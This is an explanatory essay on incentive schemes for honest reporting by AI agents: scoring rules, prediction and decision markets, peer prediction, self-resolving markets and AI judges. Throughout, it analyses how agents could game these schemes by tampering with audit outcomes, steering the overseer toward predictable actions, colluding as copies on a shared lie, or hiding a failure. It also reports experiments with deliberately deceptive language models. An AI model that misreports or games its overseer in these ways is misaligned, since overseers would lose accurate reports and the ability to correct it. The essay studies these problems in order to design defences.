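In an earlier field experiment, the economist Colin Camerer placed bets on racehorses and cancelled them about 12 minutes later, and the bets' effect on the odds disappeared within about 20 minutes. Rasooly and Rozzi suggest that this may be because bettors who see similar races repeatedly agree more about what the odds should be. Rasooly and Rozzi's own pushes may also have lasted because they were small enough to look plausible. A 5-point push is enough to take a program from 52% to 47%, past the overseer's threshold, though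 it is of little use to someone who wants to turn 50% into 90%. A real manipulator could also push repeatedly, which Rasooly and Rozzi did not do.

### Changing the outcome instead of the price

So far, the manipulator has been unable to affect whether the auditors find a fault. An agent that can affect this may not need to mislead anyone about the probability, because it can make money by changing the result to match its trade, rather than lose money by moving the price away from the truth. If the price is 50%, *b* is 100, and the agent can guarantee that the auditors will report a fault, it can buy claims until the price is close to 100% and earn nearly 69. The final price will then accurately forecast what the auditors report, even if the software is sound.

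Traders appear to have been able to influence the outcome of Bitcoin contracts on Polymarket, a large prediction market platform. Dai, Jia and Yu (2026), in *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, studied a contract that pays $1 if the price of Bitcoin is at least as high at the end of a five-minute period as at the start. Traders could buy the contract and then buy Bitcoin itself in the last few seconds, raising the price that determined whether the contract paid.

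After the contract launched in February 2026, the imbalance between buying and selling on Binance, the largest Bitcoin exchange, rose by about 50% in the last ten seconds of each period. The rise was 3.9 times as large when the contract was priced near even, where a small push was most likely to decide the outcome. About a quarter of the price movement reversed within ten seconds of these close finishes, which suggests the orders did not reflect new information about Bitcoin.

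Dai and colleagues then classed the tenth of periods with the most unusual late orders as manipulated. Normally, a side with at least a 90% chance at market prices just before the end lost only 1% of the time. When late orders went against that side in one of these periods, it lost 34% of the time. They identified 821 of about 243,000 accounts as likely manipulators because they profited in these periods. Those accounts made $8.2 million in two months, mostly at the expense of ordinary traders. Nobody observed the account holders' intentions, but hedging, the main innocent explanation, fits poorly because a contract that is almost certain to pay leaves little risk to hedge.

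The way the contract settled made a large difference. A fifteen-minute version showed only a 7% rise in late orders, probably because Bitcoin had more time to move far from its starting price. In August 2026, Polymarket began to settle the five-minute contract on an average price, soon taken over the last 60 seconds, so a ten-second push counted for only a sixth as much. The late surge in orders largely disappeared. In the 79 days before the change, 921 likely manipulators made $7.4 million in the suspicious periods. In the 79 days after it, the same accounts made $8,000. Their profits were likely to fall anyway, since Dai and colleagues had selected these accounts for their earlier profits, but late orders also stopped overturning results.

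For the software inspectors, the auditors' report settles the claim. An agent may be able to decide the result if it chooses the auditors' tests, supplies their evidence or can alter the program before they arrive. Splitting the audit among several independent auditors would work like Polymarket's average, as long as no single agent can influence them all.

### What traders do when they control the result

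In *Trading On A Rigged Game*, Chakraborty and Das model two traders who each know something relevant and later vote on the outcome. Each trades once and then votes 0 or 1, and the claim pays the average of the two votes. A trader who has lowered the price always does better by voting 0, so the trade reveals the vote.

Suppose Alice trades first and moves an LMSR price from 50% to 20%. Bob now knows that she will vote 0. He can also vote 0 and move the price to zero, or vote 1 and move it to 50%. At 20%, both choices earn him the same amount, so Alice can leave him just enough profit to go along with her. If both vote 0 and *b* is 100, she earns 47 and he earns 22. Their combined profit is the most the overseer can lose, and neither had to use what they knew.

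This happens when Bob is very likely to trade. If he is likely enough to stay out and vote honestly, Alice does better by setting the price at the outcome she expects, and the market becomes informative again. The danger is therefore greatest when the traders and the people who decide the result are the same small group. Augur, a platform where users vote to settle claims, also lets them bet on those claims.

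### Would a poll with the same stakes be safer?

Like markets, scored reports give even an agent that reported honestly a reason to make its report come true. Brier proposed the quadratic rule for weather forecasts and, as Di and colleagues note, assumed that forecasters could not influence the weather. Under the logarithmic rule with payments multiplied by 100, an agent that has reported 90% receives 220 more if the auditors find a fault than if they don't. The difference is the same for a trader who moved an LMSR price from 50% to 90%.

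Markets and separately scored polls differ more when one outcome is nearly certain. Suppose everyone puts the chance of a fault at 5%, and one agent can secretly determine what the auditors find. In an LMSR market with *b* at 100, the agent could earn up to 300 by arranging for them to find a fault, but only 5 by arranging for them to find none. In a separately scored poll, it could report the arranged result with certainty and score about 20 more than it would expect from honestly reporting 5%, whichever result it arranged. The market therefore offers a much larger reward for overturning an expected result, as the Bitcoin traders appear to have done. A poll that subtracts the other agents' average score also offers 300 for arranging a fault, because the unexpected result sharply lowers everyone else's score.

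Separate scores also let the overseer limit each agent's stake in advance. On a public order-book market, a trader can keep buying as long as others will sell, and can use several accounts. An LMSR limits the total that traders can win, but one trader may collect most of it.

None of this removes the incentive to tamper, and raising the payments to deter lies strengthens it, because the profit from fixing the result rises in proportion. To deter an inspector with 220 at stake and a one-in-ten chance of being caught tampering, the penalty would have to exceed 2,200. Di and colleagues show that consequences outside the market can keep traders honest. In their model, two employees trade on whether their own project will succeed. If working hard carries a cost or reward of suitable size, both work as they would have without the market and report honestly. If effort makes no other difference to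 them, the market may change how hard they work.

Shi, Conitzer and Guo proved in 2009 that an organiser can also design the payments so that they never reward harmful actions. This is expensive because, according to Di and colleagues, the subsidy grows in proportion to the number of agents.

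## What changes when the reports decide what is done?

An agent with no stake beyond its score can still have an incentive to steer the overseer. When the overseer acts on a report, the report affects what happens next, and the agent scores higher if the overseer picks an action whose results are easy to predict, whether or not that action is a good one.

*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) gives the example of a hospital that provides extra care to any patient whose predicted chance of dying is above 70%. Suppose a patient has a 90% chance of dying without extra care and a 20% chance with it. No forecast can be right, because any number above 70% leads to extra care and lowers the true chance to 20%, while any other number leaves it at 90%. Under the logarithmic rule, the forecast with the best expected score is 70%, the highest forecast that doesn't trigger the extra care. Researchers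 call a forecast "performative" when it influences the outcome it predicts.

The hospital could instead ask for two forecasts, one with extra care and one without, and compare them. Neither forecast affects whether the other is true. But the hospital sees only the result of the option it chooses, so it cannot score the forecast for the other one.

### Steering towards the predictable action

Suppose the overseer has found a fault in a program and can rewrite the faulty module or patch it. The rewrite has a 50% chance of working and the patch 25%. An agent knows both numbers, and the overseer will use the logarithmic rule to score the agent on whichever option the overseer tries. The probabilities come from an example by Othman and Sandholm (2010), who first analysed this problem formally.

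If the agent is honest, the overseer chooses the rewrite, and the agent expects a score of ln(0.5), or −0.69. If it instead reports 20% for the rewrite and an honest 25% for the patch, the overseer chooses the patch. The agent then expects 0.25 ln(0.25) + 0.75 ln(0.75), or −0.56. The false 20% doesn't affect its score, because nobody tries the rewrite. The overseer can't detect the lie from the agent's record either, since every forecast that the overseer can check is honest.

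Othman and Sandholm proved that no symmetric scoring rule can prevent this when a single agent reports and the overseer always takes the action that looks best. A symmetric rule treats all outcomes alike, regardless of which one the overseer wants. With two outcomes, an honest agent's expected score under a symmetric, strictly proper rule is lowest when the chance of success is 50%, and rises equally in both directions. The agent therefore likes a 25% chance of success as much as a 75% chance, and prefers either to 50%. It would share the overseer's preferences only if its expected score rose with the chance of success all the way from 0% to 100%.

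### A market for each action

The same problem arises in a decision market, where traders bet on what would follow from each possible action. *Decision Markets With Good Incentives* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2011) describes a manager who will hire one of two developers, A or B. The manager opens one market on whether the project will finish on time if A is hired, and another on whether it will finish on time if B is hired. The manager then hires the developer whose market has the higher price and cancels all bets in the other market.

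Suppose the prices are 60% for A and 80% for B, and a trader believes they should be 70% and 80%. If the trader only corrects A's price, the manager still hires B and cancels the trade on A, so the trader earns nothing. But if the trader also pushes B's price down to 69%, the manager hires A. In an LMSR market with *b* at 100, the trader then expects to make 2.2 on A and loses nothing on the false trade on B, because it is cancelled.

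The trader takes a risk only if someone else can push B's price back up before the market closes. If that happened, the manager would hire B, and the trader would expect to lose 3.1 on the false trade.

Teschner, Rothschild and Gimpel (2017), in *Manipulation in Conditional Decision Markets*, tested this online with paid participants. An automated overseer had to choose one of two urns, with the goal of drawing a black ball. Each urn held 100 balls, of which either 32 or 68 were black. Participants knew what was in the urns and traded in an LMSR market for each urn. In the first experiment, 398 people each traded alone for eight rounds, under one of four decision rules.

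| How the overseer chose | Worse urn had the higher price | Overseer drew from the worse urn |
|---|---|---|
| Drew from both urns | 17.4% | – |
| At random, ignoring prices | 18.9% | 50.0% |
| At random, favouring the higher price | 21.5% | 40.2% |
| Always the higher price | 21.8% | 21.8% |

Lone traders manipulated prices when prices affected the choice, and the extra errors appeared only in rounds where manipulation paid. The effect was small, although manipulation paid about five times as much as honest trading on average. Teschner and colleagues say that they too felt tempted to trade honestly in practice runs, because investors are used to pushing prices towards what they believe.

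In the second experiment, 186 people traded in pairs, and the manipulation seemed to disappear. In rounds where manipulation would have paid, the combined pricing error in the two markets was 0.6 points lower when prices decided the choice than when the choice was random, with a standard error of 5.0 points. For lone traders, the error was about 7.8 points higher when prices decided, and the margin of error for pairs is wide enough to include an increase that large. A second trader probably helps, but the experiment was too small to show that adding one is enough to prevent manipulation.

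A trader can also avoid being corrected by waiting until the last moment to trade. Teschner and colleagues report that traders on the American Civics Exchange, which awarded monthly prizes based on current prices, pushed prices just before the deadline until the exchange switched to a random closing time. The participants in the experiment had only eight rounds to discover such tactics, while an AI agent trained on its trading profits could have many thousands.

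### Sometimes choosing the worse option

Chen and colleagues restore the incentive for honesty by giving every action some chance of being chosen and dividing each score by that chance. Suppose the overseer picks the better-looking option 95% of the time and the other 5%. It multiplies the score for the unlikely option by 20, which exactly makes up for how seldom it tries that option. The agent's expected score is therefore the sum of its expected scores for both forecasts, whichever option looks better. In the rewrite-and-patch example, the expected score is −1.26 for honest reports and −1.48 if the agent reports 20% for the rewrite.

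Chen and colleagues prove that no scoring rule can make a decision market strictly reward honesty unless every action has some chance of being chosen, however bad it looks. The smaller that chance is, the more the overseer can lose. With *b* at 100 and an opening price of 50%, a 5% chance of choosing an action raises the overseer's maximum loss on that action's market from 69 to 1,386, and a 0.1% chance raises it to about 69,000. Larger payments also distort the reports of agents that dislike risk. Hudson adds that AI agents in training need more data to learn from actions that are chosen less often.

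The overseer must also keep its word. Chen and colleagues concede that it is "simply not credible" for a manager to risk hiring the slower developer after seeing the forecasts. An overseer could hand the choice to software it can't override, but would then have to accept the occasional bad action.

In the urn experiment, randomising the choice did not noticeably reduce manipulation, and it nearly doubled the number of wrong choices. But Teschner and colleagues say their random rule only weakened the incentive to manipulate, so the experiment wasn't a clean test of the repair. Dividing the scores by each action's chance of being chosen is meant to remove that incentive entirely. Wang and Pfeiffer (2021), in *Securities Based Decision Markets*, show how to build this adjustment into claims that agents can trade.

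### Paying the agent in shares of the result

The overseer could instead give the agent a share of the benefit the overseer gets from the action. The agent then gains most from the action that benefits the overseer most. Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Decision Scoring Rules*, show that the overseer can also learn how good the agent expects the action to be by selling the agent shares at a rising price.

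In the simplest version, the agent recommends an action and reports its expected benefit, *m*. It then receives *m* × *y* − *m*²/2, where *y* is the actual benefit. This is the same as buying *m* shares that pay *y* each, at a price that starts at zero and rises to *m*. As in an LMSR market, the agent does best to buy until the price reaches its own estimate, which means reporting *m* honestly. If *y* is 1 when the repair works and 0 when it doesn't, the agent expects 0.125 from recommending the rewrite and 0.031 from recommending the patch.

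But the overseer can't use such payments to learn much else. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that a rule that always rewards the best recommendation cannot also strictly reward honesty about any feature of the outcomes except their expected benefit. For instance, the agent would have no incentive to reveal that a rewrite with a good average result also has a 2% chance of destroying the data. If the overseer added a Brier score for the full forecast, the agent would again prefer predictable actions, even ones certain to turn out badly.

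When there are several agents, none can be allowed to profit from a project's failure. An ordinary market rewards an agent for finding a flaw in a project and betting against it, but an agent that has made such a bet would want the overseer to choose a project that fails.

*Minimum-Regret Contracts for Principal-Expert Problems* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2020) considers how much of the profit an overseer should give its agents when it doesn't know what their research will cost them. To limit its worst-case shortfall against an ideal arrangement, the overseer should give each of *n* agents 1/(*n* + 1) of the profit. With three agents, it would keep only a quarter. The agents must also share any losses, which human experts may refuse to do. Neither problem matters much when the payment is a training signal, because a high score takes nothing from the overseer's profit and a negative score is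 easy to assign.

A more serious problem for AI agents is that the overseer has to put a value on every outcome. Hudson points out that this is often difficult, and that an outcome may change what the overseer values or its ability to report those values. For example, an agent rewarded according to the overseer's reported satisfaction could gain by hiding a failure.

### Making two forecasters compete

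Hudson's own solution needs at least two agents, but no random choices and no measure of the overseer's benefit. After the overseer acts, it applies Kilgour and Gerchak's competitive rule to the forecasts for the action it took, so agent *i* receives

*s*(*p*ᵢ) − the average of *s*(*p*ⱼ) over the other agents,

where *s* is a symmetric, strictly proper score and each *p* is an agent's forecast for that action. The scores always add up to zero, so a more predictable action no longer helps anyone. It raises every honest agent's score by the same amount, and the subtraction cancels the gain.

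Suppose two agents both know that the rewrite has a 50% chance of working and the patch has a 25% chance. The overseer judges each option by the higher of the two forecasts. If one agent reports 20% for the rewrite and the other reports 50%, the overseer still chooses the rewrite, and the agent that reported 20% expects to lose 0.22. If both report 20%, the overseer chooses the patch and both expect zero. But either agent could switch to reporting 50%. The overseer would then choose the rewrite, and that agent would expect to gain 0.22.

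Exaggeration fails for a similar reason. If both agents report 60% for the patch, the overseer chooses it. Either agent could then report an honest 25% without changing the decision, because the other agent's 60% is enough for the overseer to choose the patch. The agent that switched would expect to gain 0.25.

Hudson's proof generalises these steps. In any equilibrium, every agent expects a score of zero. If the reports would lead the overseer to the wrong action, some agent could expect more than zero by correcting its forecast, so those reports can't be an equilibrium. Hudson also proves that any symmetric rule that achieves this must be zero-sum in this way, and concludes that incentives for honest conditional forecasts are unlikely to arise by accident.

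If there are only two agents, the overseer can use the mean of their forecasts. With three or more, a single honest agent may be unable to outweigh an understatement by all the others. The preprint of *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) solves this by leaving a randomly chosen agent out of the mean on rare occasions. Forecasts for rejected actions can still be somewhat false under any of these methods. If the overseer wants accurate forecasts for several acceptable actions, it can choose among them at random. Unlike in Chen and colleagues' scheme, it never has to risk taking a terrible action.

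The proof assumes that every agent knows the true probabilities, but an overseer usually consults several agents because they know different things. Suppose both agents know that the rewrite has a 50% chance of working, but only one has tested the patch and found that its chance is 45%. The other still believes the patch has a 25% chance and reports that. The better-informed agent expects to tie with its rival if the overseer chooses the rewrite, because their forecasts for it are the same. If it reports 51% for the patch, the overseer chooses the patch, and the agent expects to beat its rival by 0.09. A rival that anticipated this might change its own forecast, but Hudson's theorem doesn't establish what would happen then.

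Using two copies of one model makes the assumption more plausible, since they know the same things. It also makes it easier for them to coordinate, and copies that tell the same lie both score zero, just as two honest copies would.

### Hudson's experiment

Hudson tested the rule on small neural networks in an artificial setting with eight actions, eight outcomes and eight variables describing the situation. Another network, with random settings, determined the true probabilities. A simulated overseer was more likely to choose actions that looked better in the forecasts. Hudson trained the forecasting models with a logarithmic score and let the training account for how each forecast changed the overseer's choice, so the models learned to steer that choice whenever doing so raised their scores.

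Without the zero-sum rule, the models became very accurate about the actions the overseer chose, but their accuracy across all eight actions rose at first and then fell sharply. The overseer's benefit stopped improving at the same point. With the zero-sum rule, both the overall accuracy and the benefit kept improving. The results were similar whether a model competed against an identical copy or against a slightly different forecast, which Hudson produced by randomly switching off parts of the same network.

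Hudson then tried to train steering out of models that had already learned it. Competition between slightly different forecasts reduced steering faster and further than training that removed the reward for it. The results held when Hudson used the Brier score, averaged the forecasts or added more competitors. But the competitors were always versions of one network, so the experiment hardly tested agents with different information. It also didn't include anything like a language model reasoning about its overseer.

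### When the agent wants approval

Zero-sum scoring removes an agent's interest in the decision only where that interest comes from the score itself. An agent that wants a plan approved for other reasons still has a stake in the decision. Lovén and Tarkoma show that when an overseer both scores reports and uses them to decide on approval, the overseer's best approval rule always gives some agents a reason to exaggerate, as long as approval isn't worth so much that the scoring penalty for lying is small by comparison for every agent.

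The overseer can allow for this by requiring a higher reported probability. Suppose it wants to approve any plan with at least a 50% chance of success, approval is worth 0.02 to the agent, and the overseer uses the quadratic rule. An agent is then willing to exaggerate by up to 10 percentage points, so the overseer should approve only reports of 60% or more. An agent that believes its plan has a 55% chance of success will report 60% and win approval, while one that believes the chance is 45% would lose more by exaggerating enough than it would gain from approval. The overseer approves exactly the plans it would have approved if it could see the agents' beliefs, although it can now infer from a report of 60% only that the agent's belief lies between 50% and 60%.

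To set the threshold, the overseer must know how much the agent values approval. Wüthrich, York and Parkes show in *Belief Elicitation from Agents with Competing Incentives* that if the size of agents' stakes is unknown, no payment scheme with a finite budget can rule out manipulation entirely.

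## What if nobody can check the answer?

Scored reports and markets both need a settled answer. Without one, the overseer can't compute a score or pay out a claim.

Many important questions never get a verified answer. *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) gives as examples the effect of a policy, what will happen in the distant future, and whether a social media post is misinformation. In the software example, the auditors might be less capable than the agents and miss the subtlest faults.

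### Paying a report for what it predicts

Peer prediction uses another agent's report in place of the missing answer. Suppose half of all programs have a hidden fault, and each inspector runs a separate test that gives the right result 80% of the time. The overseer picks one inspector as the source, another as the target, and a third agent or a formula as the predictor.

Before seeing any reports, the predictor puts the chance that the target will report a fault at 50%. It then reads the source's report. If the source reports a fault, the predictor raises its estimate to 68%, because two such tests agree 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). Finally, the overseer looks at what the target reported and pays the source

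ln(probability of the target's report after seeing the source's) − ln(probability before).

The source scores ln(0.68/0.5), or 0.31, if the target also reports a fault, and ln(0.32/0.5), or −0.45, if the target reports no fault. A source whose test found a fault therefore expects to score 0.07 by reporting it and −0.21 by lying. The overseer can score the predictor with the ordinary logarithmic rule, because the target's report is an outcome the overseer can observe.

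Each inspector therefore does best by being honest if the others are, which makes honesty an equilibrium. But it isn't the only one. Suppose every inspector reports "no fault" without running a test, and the predictor knows this. The source's report then adds nothing to the prediction, so everyone earns zero. An inspector that ran its test and reported honestly would still earn zero, because its result wouldn't help predict a target that always gives the same answer. Each inspector earns 0.07 more when all are honest, but if a test costs more than that, they are better off all reporting "no fault" without testing.

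Other equilibria are harder to rule out. If every inspector reports the opposite of what it found, and the predictor knows this, they earn as much as honest inspectors. They could also agree to report a fault whenever a program is unusually long. If half of all programs are long and the predictor can't see their length, the source's report would let the predictor predict the target's report with certainty. Each source would earn ln(1/0.5), or 0.69, about ten times the reward for honesty. The rule rewards a report for helping to predict another report, whether or not either one answers the overseer's question.

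### What people do

*Trick or Treat* (Gao, Mao and colleagues, 2014) was the first controlled experiment on which equilibrium people reach. Online workers played in groups of three or four for 20 or 30 rounds. In each round, a house secretly gave each player either M&M's or gummy bears. One type of house gave out M&M's 20% of the time and the other 70%, and players didn't know which type they were visiting. Each player then told a clown which candy they had received. The clown couldn't check, so it paid each player by comparing their claim with the others' claims.

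In the first version, if both players claimed M&M's, each got $1.50, and if both claimed gummy bears, each got $1.20. If their claims differed, the player who claimed M&M's got 10 cents and the other got 30 cents. Honesty was an equilibrium and earned players an average of 91 cents, but they could earn $1.50 every time if both always claimed M&M's. The researchers then changed the payments three times to make uninformative answers less attractive.

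| Payment rule | Average pay if all are honest | Pay if all make the same claim | Games that ended in a fixed, empty pattern | Games that ended in honesty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching on M&M's pays most | $0.91 | $1.50 or $1.20 | 46% (all M&M's) | about 5% |
| Both matches pay the same | $0.98 | $1.50 | 36% (all gummy bears) | under 4% |
| Four players, matching everyone is not an equilibrium | $0.90 | $0.80 | under 5% | none |
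| Four players, matching everyone pays little | $0.50 | $0.15 | under 2% | none |

The last two rules stopped players from settling on empty answers but did not make them honest. Under the third rule, more than half of the players used a strategy close to random. A separate group played alone for a flat 90 cents per round, and two-thirds of that group told the truth in every round.

These results don't establish that peer prediction makes people less honest. The players learned the truth without effort, whereas inspectors paid a flat fee might not bother to run their tests. Pay also wasn't the only difference between the groups, because the flat-pay players couldn't see anyone else's claims. Everyone else played repeatedly with the same partners, which made it easier to coordinate. *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (2016) adds that nobody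 told the players that honesty was an equilibrium, though a real organiser would have good reason to tell them.

Other tests with people have had mixed results. Gao and colleagues cite a 2012 survey in which psychologists admitted to more questionable research practices when a related payment method rewarded honesty. Garcin and Faltings ran a public platform on which peer prediction performed about as well as prediction markets (*Swissnoise*, 2014). But *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) describes a trial of long-term forecasting in which every group had a larger average error than a random guesser.

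Later designs, including the one in *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (2016), use many questions to address empty answers. A simple version pays two agents based on how often their answers to the same question match, minus how often their answers to different questions match. Honest inspectors' answers would match 68% of the time for the same program and 50% of the time for different programs, so they would earn 0.18. Inspectors that always report "no fault" would match 100% of the time in both cases and earn nothing. But inspectors that reported on program length would earn 0.5, so this version still rewards agreement about the wrong thing.

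### Language models as sources and predictors

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, applied peer prediction to language models that write out their reasoning. The predictor is a separate language model. It assigns a probability to the exact text of the target's answer, once with the source's answer in view and once without it. If *A*ₛ is the source's answer, *A*ₜ the target's, and *P*ⱼ the probability that predictor *j* assigns, the source's score is the sum of

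ln *P*ⱼ(*A*ₜ | *A*ₛ) − ln *P*ⱼ(*A*ₜ)

over all targets and predictors. Each model takes a turn as source and as target. The predictor also sees how the same two models answered some earlier questions, so it can learn how their answers are related. The idea is that a model that has solved a problem can help predict where others will go wrong, but a model that has got it wrong is little help in predicting a correct solution.

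In the training experiment, the researchers fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. They then tried to restore the accuracy without using any known answers. Four copies of the original model answered each question, one of them instructed to deceive, and a much smaller predictor, with 135 million parameters, scored the answers. The researchers trained the damaged model on 120,000 pairs to prefer high-scoring answers to low-scoring ones, and it recovered most of its lost accuracy. Training it on grades assigned directly by a 7-billion-parameter model worked less well. But three of the four copies had no instructions to deceive, so the experiment shows recovery only for cases where most of the answers being compared are honest.

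The method also ranked models by ability. In a test with a 7-billion-parameter predictor and 37,079 questions from 85 subject areas, Llama models with 405 billion parameters tended to outscore those with 70 billion, which tended to outscore those with 8 billion.

Surprisingly, the scores separated honest and deceptive versions of the same model better as the model's size increased relative to the predictor's, even when the model was more than 100 times the predictor's size. By contrast, judges grading answers directly did worse than random guessing when the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times their size.

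Qiu and colleagues explain this by how much the predictor depends on the source. A strong predictor can work out much of the answer alone, so the source's answer makes little difference. A weak predictor relies heavily on the source, so an honest answer helps a lot and a deceptive one does a lot of harm. The researchers found the same trend with a model that had learned to mislead through ordinary training on human feedback, without being told to deceive.

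### When half the group is lying

The proof that honesty is an equilibrium covers one model lying while all the others are honest, but not several models lying together. Qiu and colleagues tested that case separately, using four 8-billion-parameter models and a single 7-billion-parameter predictor. One deceptive model scored worse than the honest ones, but when two or three were deceptive, they scored better. This makes sense because at least half of the answers to be predicted were then lies, and one lie can help predict another.

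A much smaller predictor, with 360 million parameters, did better. Its scores still favoured the honest models when half the group was deceptive, but the results were mixed when three of the four were. Another test compared each model's scores for honesty and deception while the other models' behaviour stayed the same. With this predictor, honesty scored higher overall, even in a group with three liars. An individual model can therefore have a reason to be honest even when an overseer can't reliably use the scores to tell who is lying.

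The proof also assumes that all the models and predictors share the same prior beliefs. A second theorem drops this assumption but needs many more participants. The number depends on the limits set on how strongly one model's answer can indicate another's and on how far their prior beliefs can differ. For a question with four possible answers and both limits at 0.5 on the theorem's logarithmic scale, the formula requires about 720 participants and 720 predictors for a 95% chance that no model can gain more than 0.1 by lying. The training experiment used four participants and one predictor, so its success is evidence about those models and doesn't follow from the theorem.

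Results also varied by subject. The correlation between a model's average score in a field and its accuracy there was about 0.8 in mathematics and biology. It was 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge, where less accurate models tended to score higher. Qiu and colleagues suggest that models may disagree less in their prior beliefs about science and mathematics, but they leave the cause open. The method therefore seems to work better in mathematics than in the humanities, where an overseer is more likely to need it because there is no checkable answer.

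The results also depend on the choice of predictor. In a test on models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, the correlation between scores and the correctness of individual answers was 0.19 with a 0.5-billion-parameter predictor, −0.04 with a 3-billion-parameter one and −0.16 with a 7-billion-parameter one. Direct grading by a 7-billion-parameter judge had a higher correlation, 0.24. The predictor's size relative to the model doesn't fully explain the results. A 3-billion-parameter predictor gave the honest version of a 7-billion-parameter model the higher score on only 44% of questions, while a 7-billion-parameter predictor did so on 81% for a much smaller model.

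Qiu and colleagues advise choosing a predictor by testing several on questions with known answers. This is sensible, but the overseer still needs some questions whose answers it can check, and must hope that a predictor that does well on those will also do well on the rest.

### A market that settles itself

Srinivasan and colleagues designed a market that uses its own last report as the outcome. They first show why an overseer can't just reward one agent for agreeing with another. Suppose Alice and Bob each run a test that is 80% reliable on a program with a 50% chance of a fault. Alice's test finds a fault, so she believes the chance is 80%. If Bob reports without seeing her report, he will say 80% or 20% depending on his test, and she expects his report to average 61%. If the overseer scores Alice against Bob's report, she therefore does best to say 61% instead of the 80% she believes.

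Letting Bob see Alice's report first creates a different problem. Suppose only 5% of programs have faults, and Alice's test indicates a fault in this one. She now believes the chance of a fault is 17%. If she reports 17%, Bob may well remain unsure, and two uncertain reports score badly under the logarithmic rule even when they match. If she reports 1%, as she would if her test had found nothing, Bob will believe the chance is 5% or less whatever his own test finds. Alice raises her expected score from −0.46 to −0.09 by hiding the evidence of a fault.

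Their solution is to score Alice against someone who knows much more than she does. Agents report one at a time, and each sees all the earlier reports. After every report, the market closes with a fixed probability. If an agent moved the price from *q* to *p*, and the last report is *r*, it receives

*b*[*r* ln(*p*/*q*) + (1 − *r*) ln((1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*))].

This is the LMSR payment with the last report in place of the outcome. With *b* at 100, an agent that moved the price from 50% to 80% would gain 33 if the last report was 90% and lose 50 if it was 30%.

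The last *k* agents receive a flat fee. Each earlier agent is therefore scored against a final report that draws on at least *k* findings it didn't have. With enough of these findings, Alice's own report hardly affects the final one, and her best prediction of it is what she honestly believes. Because the close is random, no agent knows, when it reports, whether it will receive the flat fee.

The paper's formula guarantees strict honesty when *k* is 9, for tests that are 80% reliable and even odds of a fault, so an overseer with three inspectors could not use this guarantee. If the market had a 5% chance of closing after each report, it would last for 20 reports on average, and each agent's report would have a 63% chance of being scored.

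The theorem also assumes that agents are risk-neutral, reason perfectly and share a prior, and that all of them know this about one another. Different findings must lead to different beliefs, and each agent's finding must be somewhat informative but never conclusive. The findings must also be independent conditional on the true answer. Thirty copies of one model that all make the same mistake would violate this condition, and the final report would confirm the mistake. Even when all the conditions hold, the market has an empty equilibrium in which everyone repeats the opening price. Agents earn nothing in this equilibrium, which makes it less attractive than the empty answers in the candy experiment.

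### Settling on the evidence

*Evidence Markets* (Hossain, Andrade and colleagues, 2026) proposes settling a market on the evidence that traders submit. Its main example is a market on which of several language models is best at a task. Traders bet on the models and can also submit test questions with answers. After the market collects a set number of questions, it picks the winning model by lottery, and models that answered more questions correctly have a better chance of winning.

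The lottery limits how much a trader can gain by holding back questions that hurt its bet. Suppose the market needs 100 questions, and model A answers 70% of them correctly while model B answers 50%. The odds depend on a setting called the temperature. A has an 88% chance of winning at a temperature of 0.1, but only a 55% chance at a temperature of 1. A trader who holds ten of the questions could change A's chance by at most 5 percentage points at a temperature of 1, and by at most 50 points at 0.1. The overseer therefore has to choose between protection from selective evidence and a result that reflects which model did better. It can still count the correct answers itself and ignore the lottery, which serves mainly to settle the bets.

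The market also pays traders for useful evidence. It lowers *b* as this evidence accumulates and pays the difference to the trader who supplied it. If a submission lowers *b* from 100 to 95 when the price is 50%, the trader gains about 3.5 whoever wins, without placing a bet.

The proofs cover traders who withhold evidence but not traders who fabricate it. Someone has to reject false, irrelevant or duplicate submissions, and Hossain and colleagues explain that peer prediction is a poor fit for this because a reviewer who has bet on model A has a reason to reject evidence for model B. They suggest using an AI judge instead. A trader could challenge the judge's decisions by staking money, which the trader loses if the challenge fails. They concede that the judge "remains a centralized point of failure", and they have not tested the market in an experiment.

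### Letting AI judges decide

AI judges could also settle ordinary claims when a human audit would be too slow or expensive. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (Kota, 2026) tested this on 1,189 questions that staff at the prediction market Kalshi had already settled. Three language models read the same search results and decided whether each event had happened. The best single model was right 82.4% of the time, and a vote weighted by the models' confidence was right 83.4% of the time. If the models' errors had been independent, a majority vote should have been right about 91% of the time.

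Agreement still helped show which questions needed a human. When all three models agreed and their average confidence was high, which happened on 47% of the questions, they were right 97.9% of the time. When they split two to one, the majority was right only 58% of the time. An overseer could accept the confident, unanimous verdicts and have people check the rest.

In a second version, the models read one another's reasoning before giving a final answer, and accuracy was only 76%. Kota attributes the drop to confident models talking others out of correct answers. But persuasion can explain very little of it, because the models changed their answers only 88 times, 45 for the worse and 43 for the better.

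Settling a market with an AI judge also gives traders a reason to predict the judge's verdict rather than the truth. In one example, three judges had to decide whether the first US budget reconciliation bill to become law would cut at least $800 billion from Medicaid. The correct answer was yes, and the search results pointed to cuts of about $825 billion, but all three judges answered no because no source confirmed that the bill had become law. If their verdict had settled the market, a trader who knew how cautious the judges were would have profited by betting on no.

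## What can a group of agents gain by colluding, and what does a joint lie cost it?

Agents may collude to get more reward from the mechanism, without caring what the overseer believes. Or they may share a goal outside the mechanism, such as getting a program released, and be willing to give up some reward to mislead the overseer. A mechanism that protects well against one of these aims can protect badly against the other.

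### A profit whatever the auditors find

Suppose three inspectors believe the chance of a fault is 40%, 50% and 90%, and the overseer gives each a separate quadratic score. If they report honestly, their scores add up to 1.76 if there is a fault and 0.56 if there is none. If all three instead report their mean, 60%, the totals are 2.04 and 0.84, so the group gains 0.28 either way. Neyman and Roughgarden use the same three beliefs but give the gain as 0.14 because they halve the penalties.

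Arbitrage from collusion is a joint misreport that raises a group's total reward whatever the outcome. *Strictly Proper Mechanisms with Cooperating Players* (Chun and Shachter, 2012) proves that on a yes-or-no question, every strictly proper scoring rule allows this arbitrage if the overseer scores agents separately and at least two colluders disagree.

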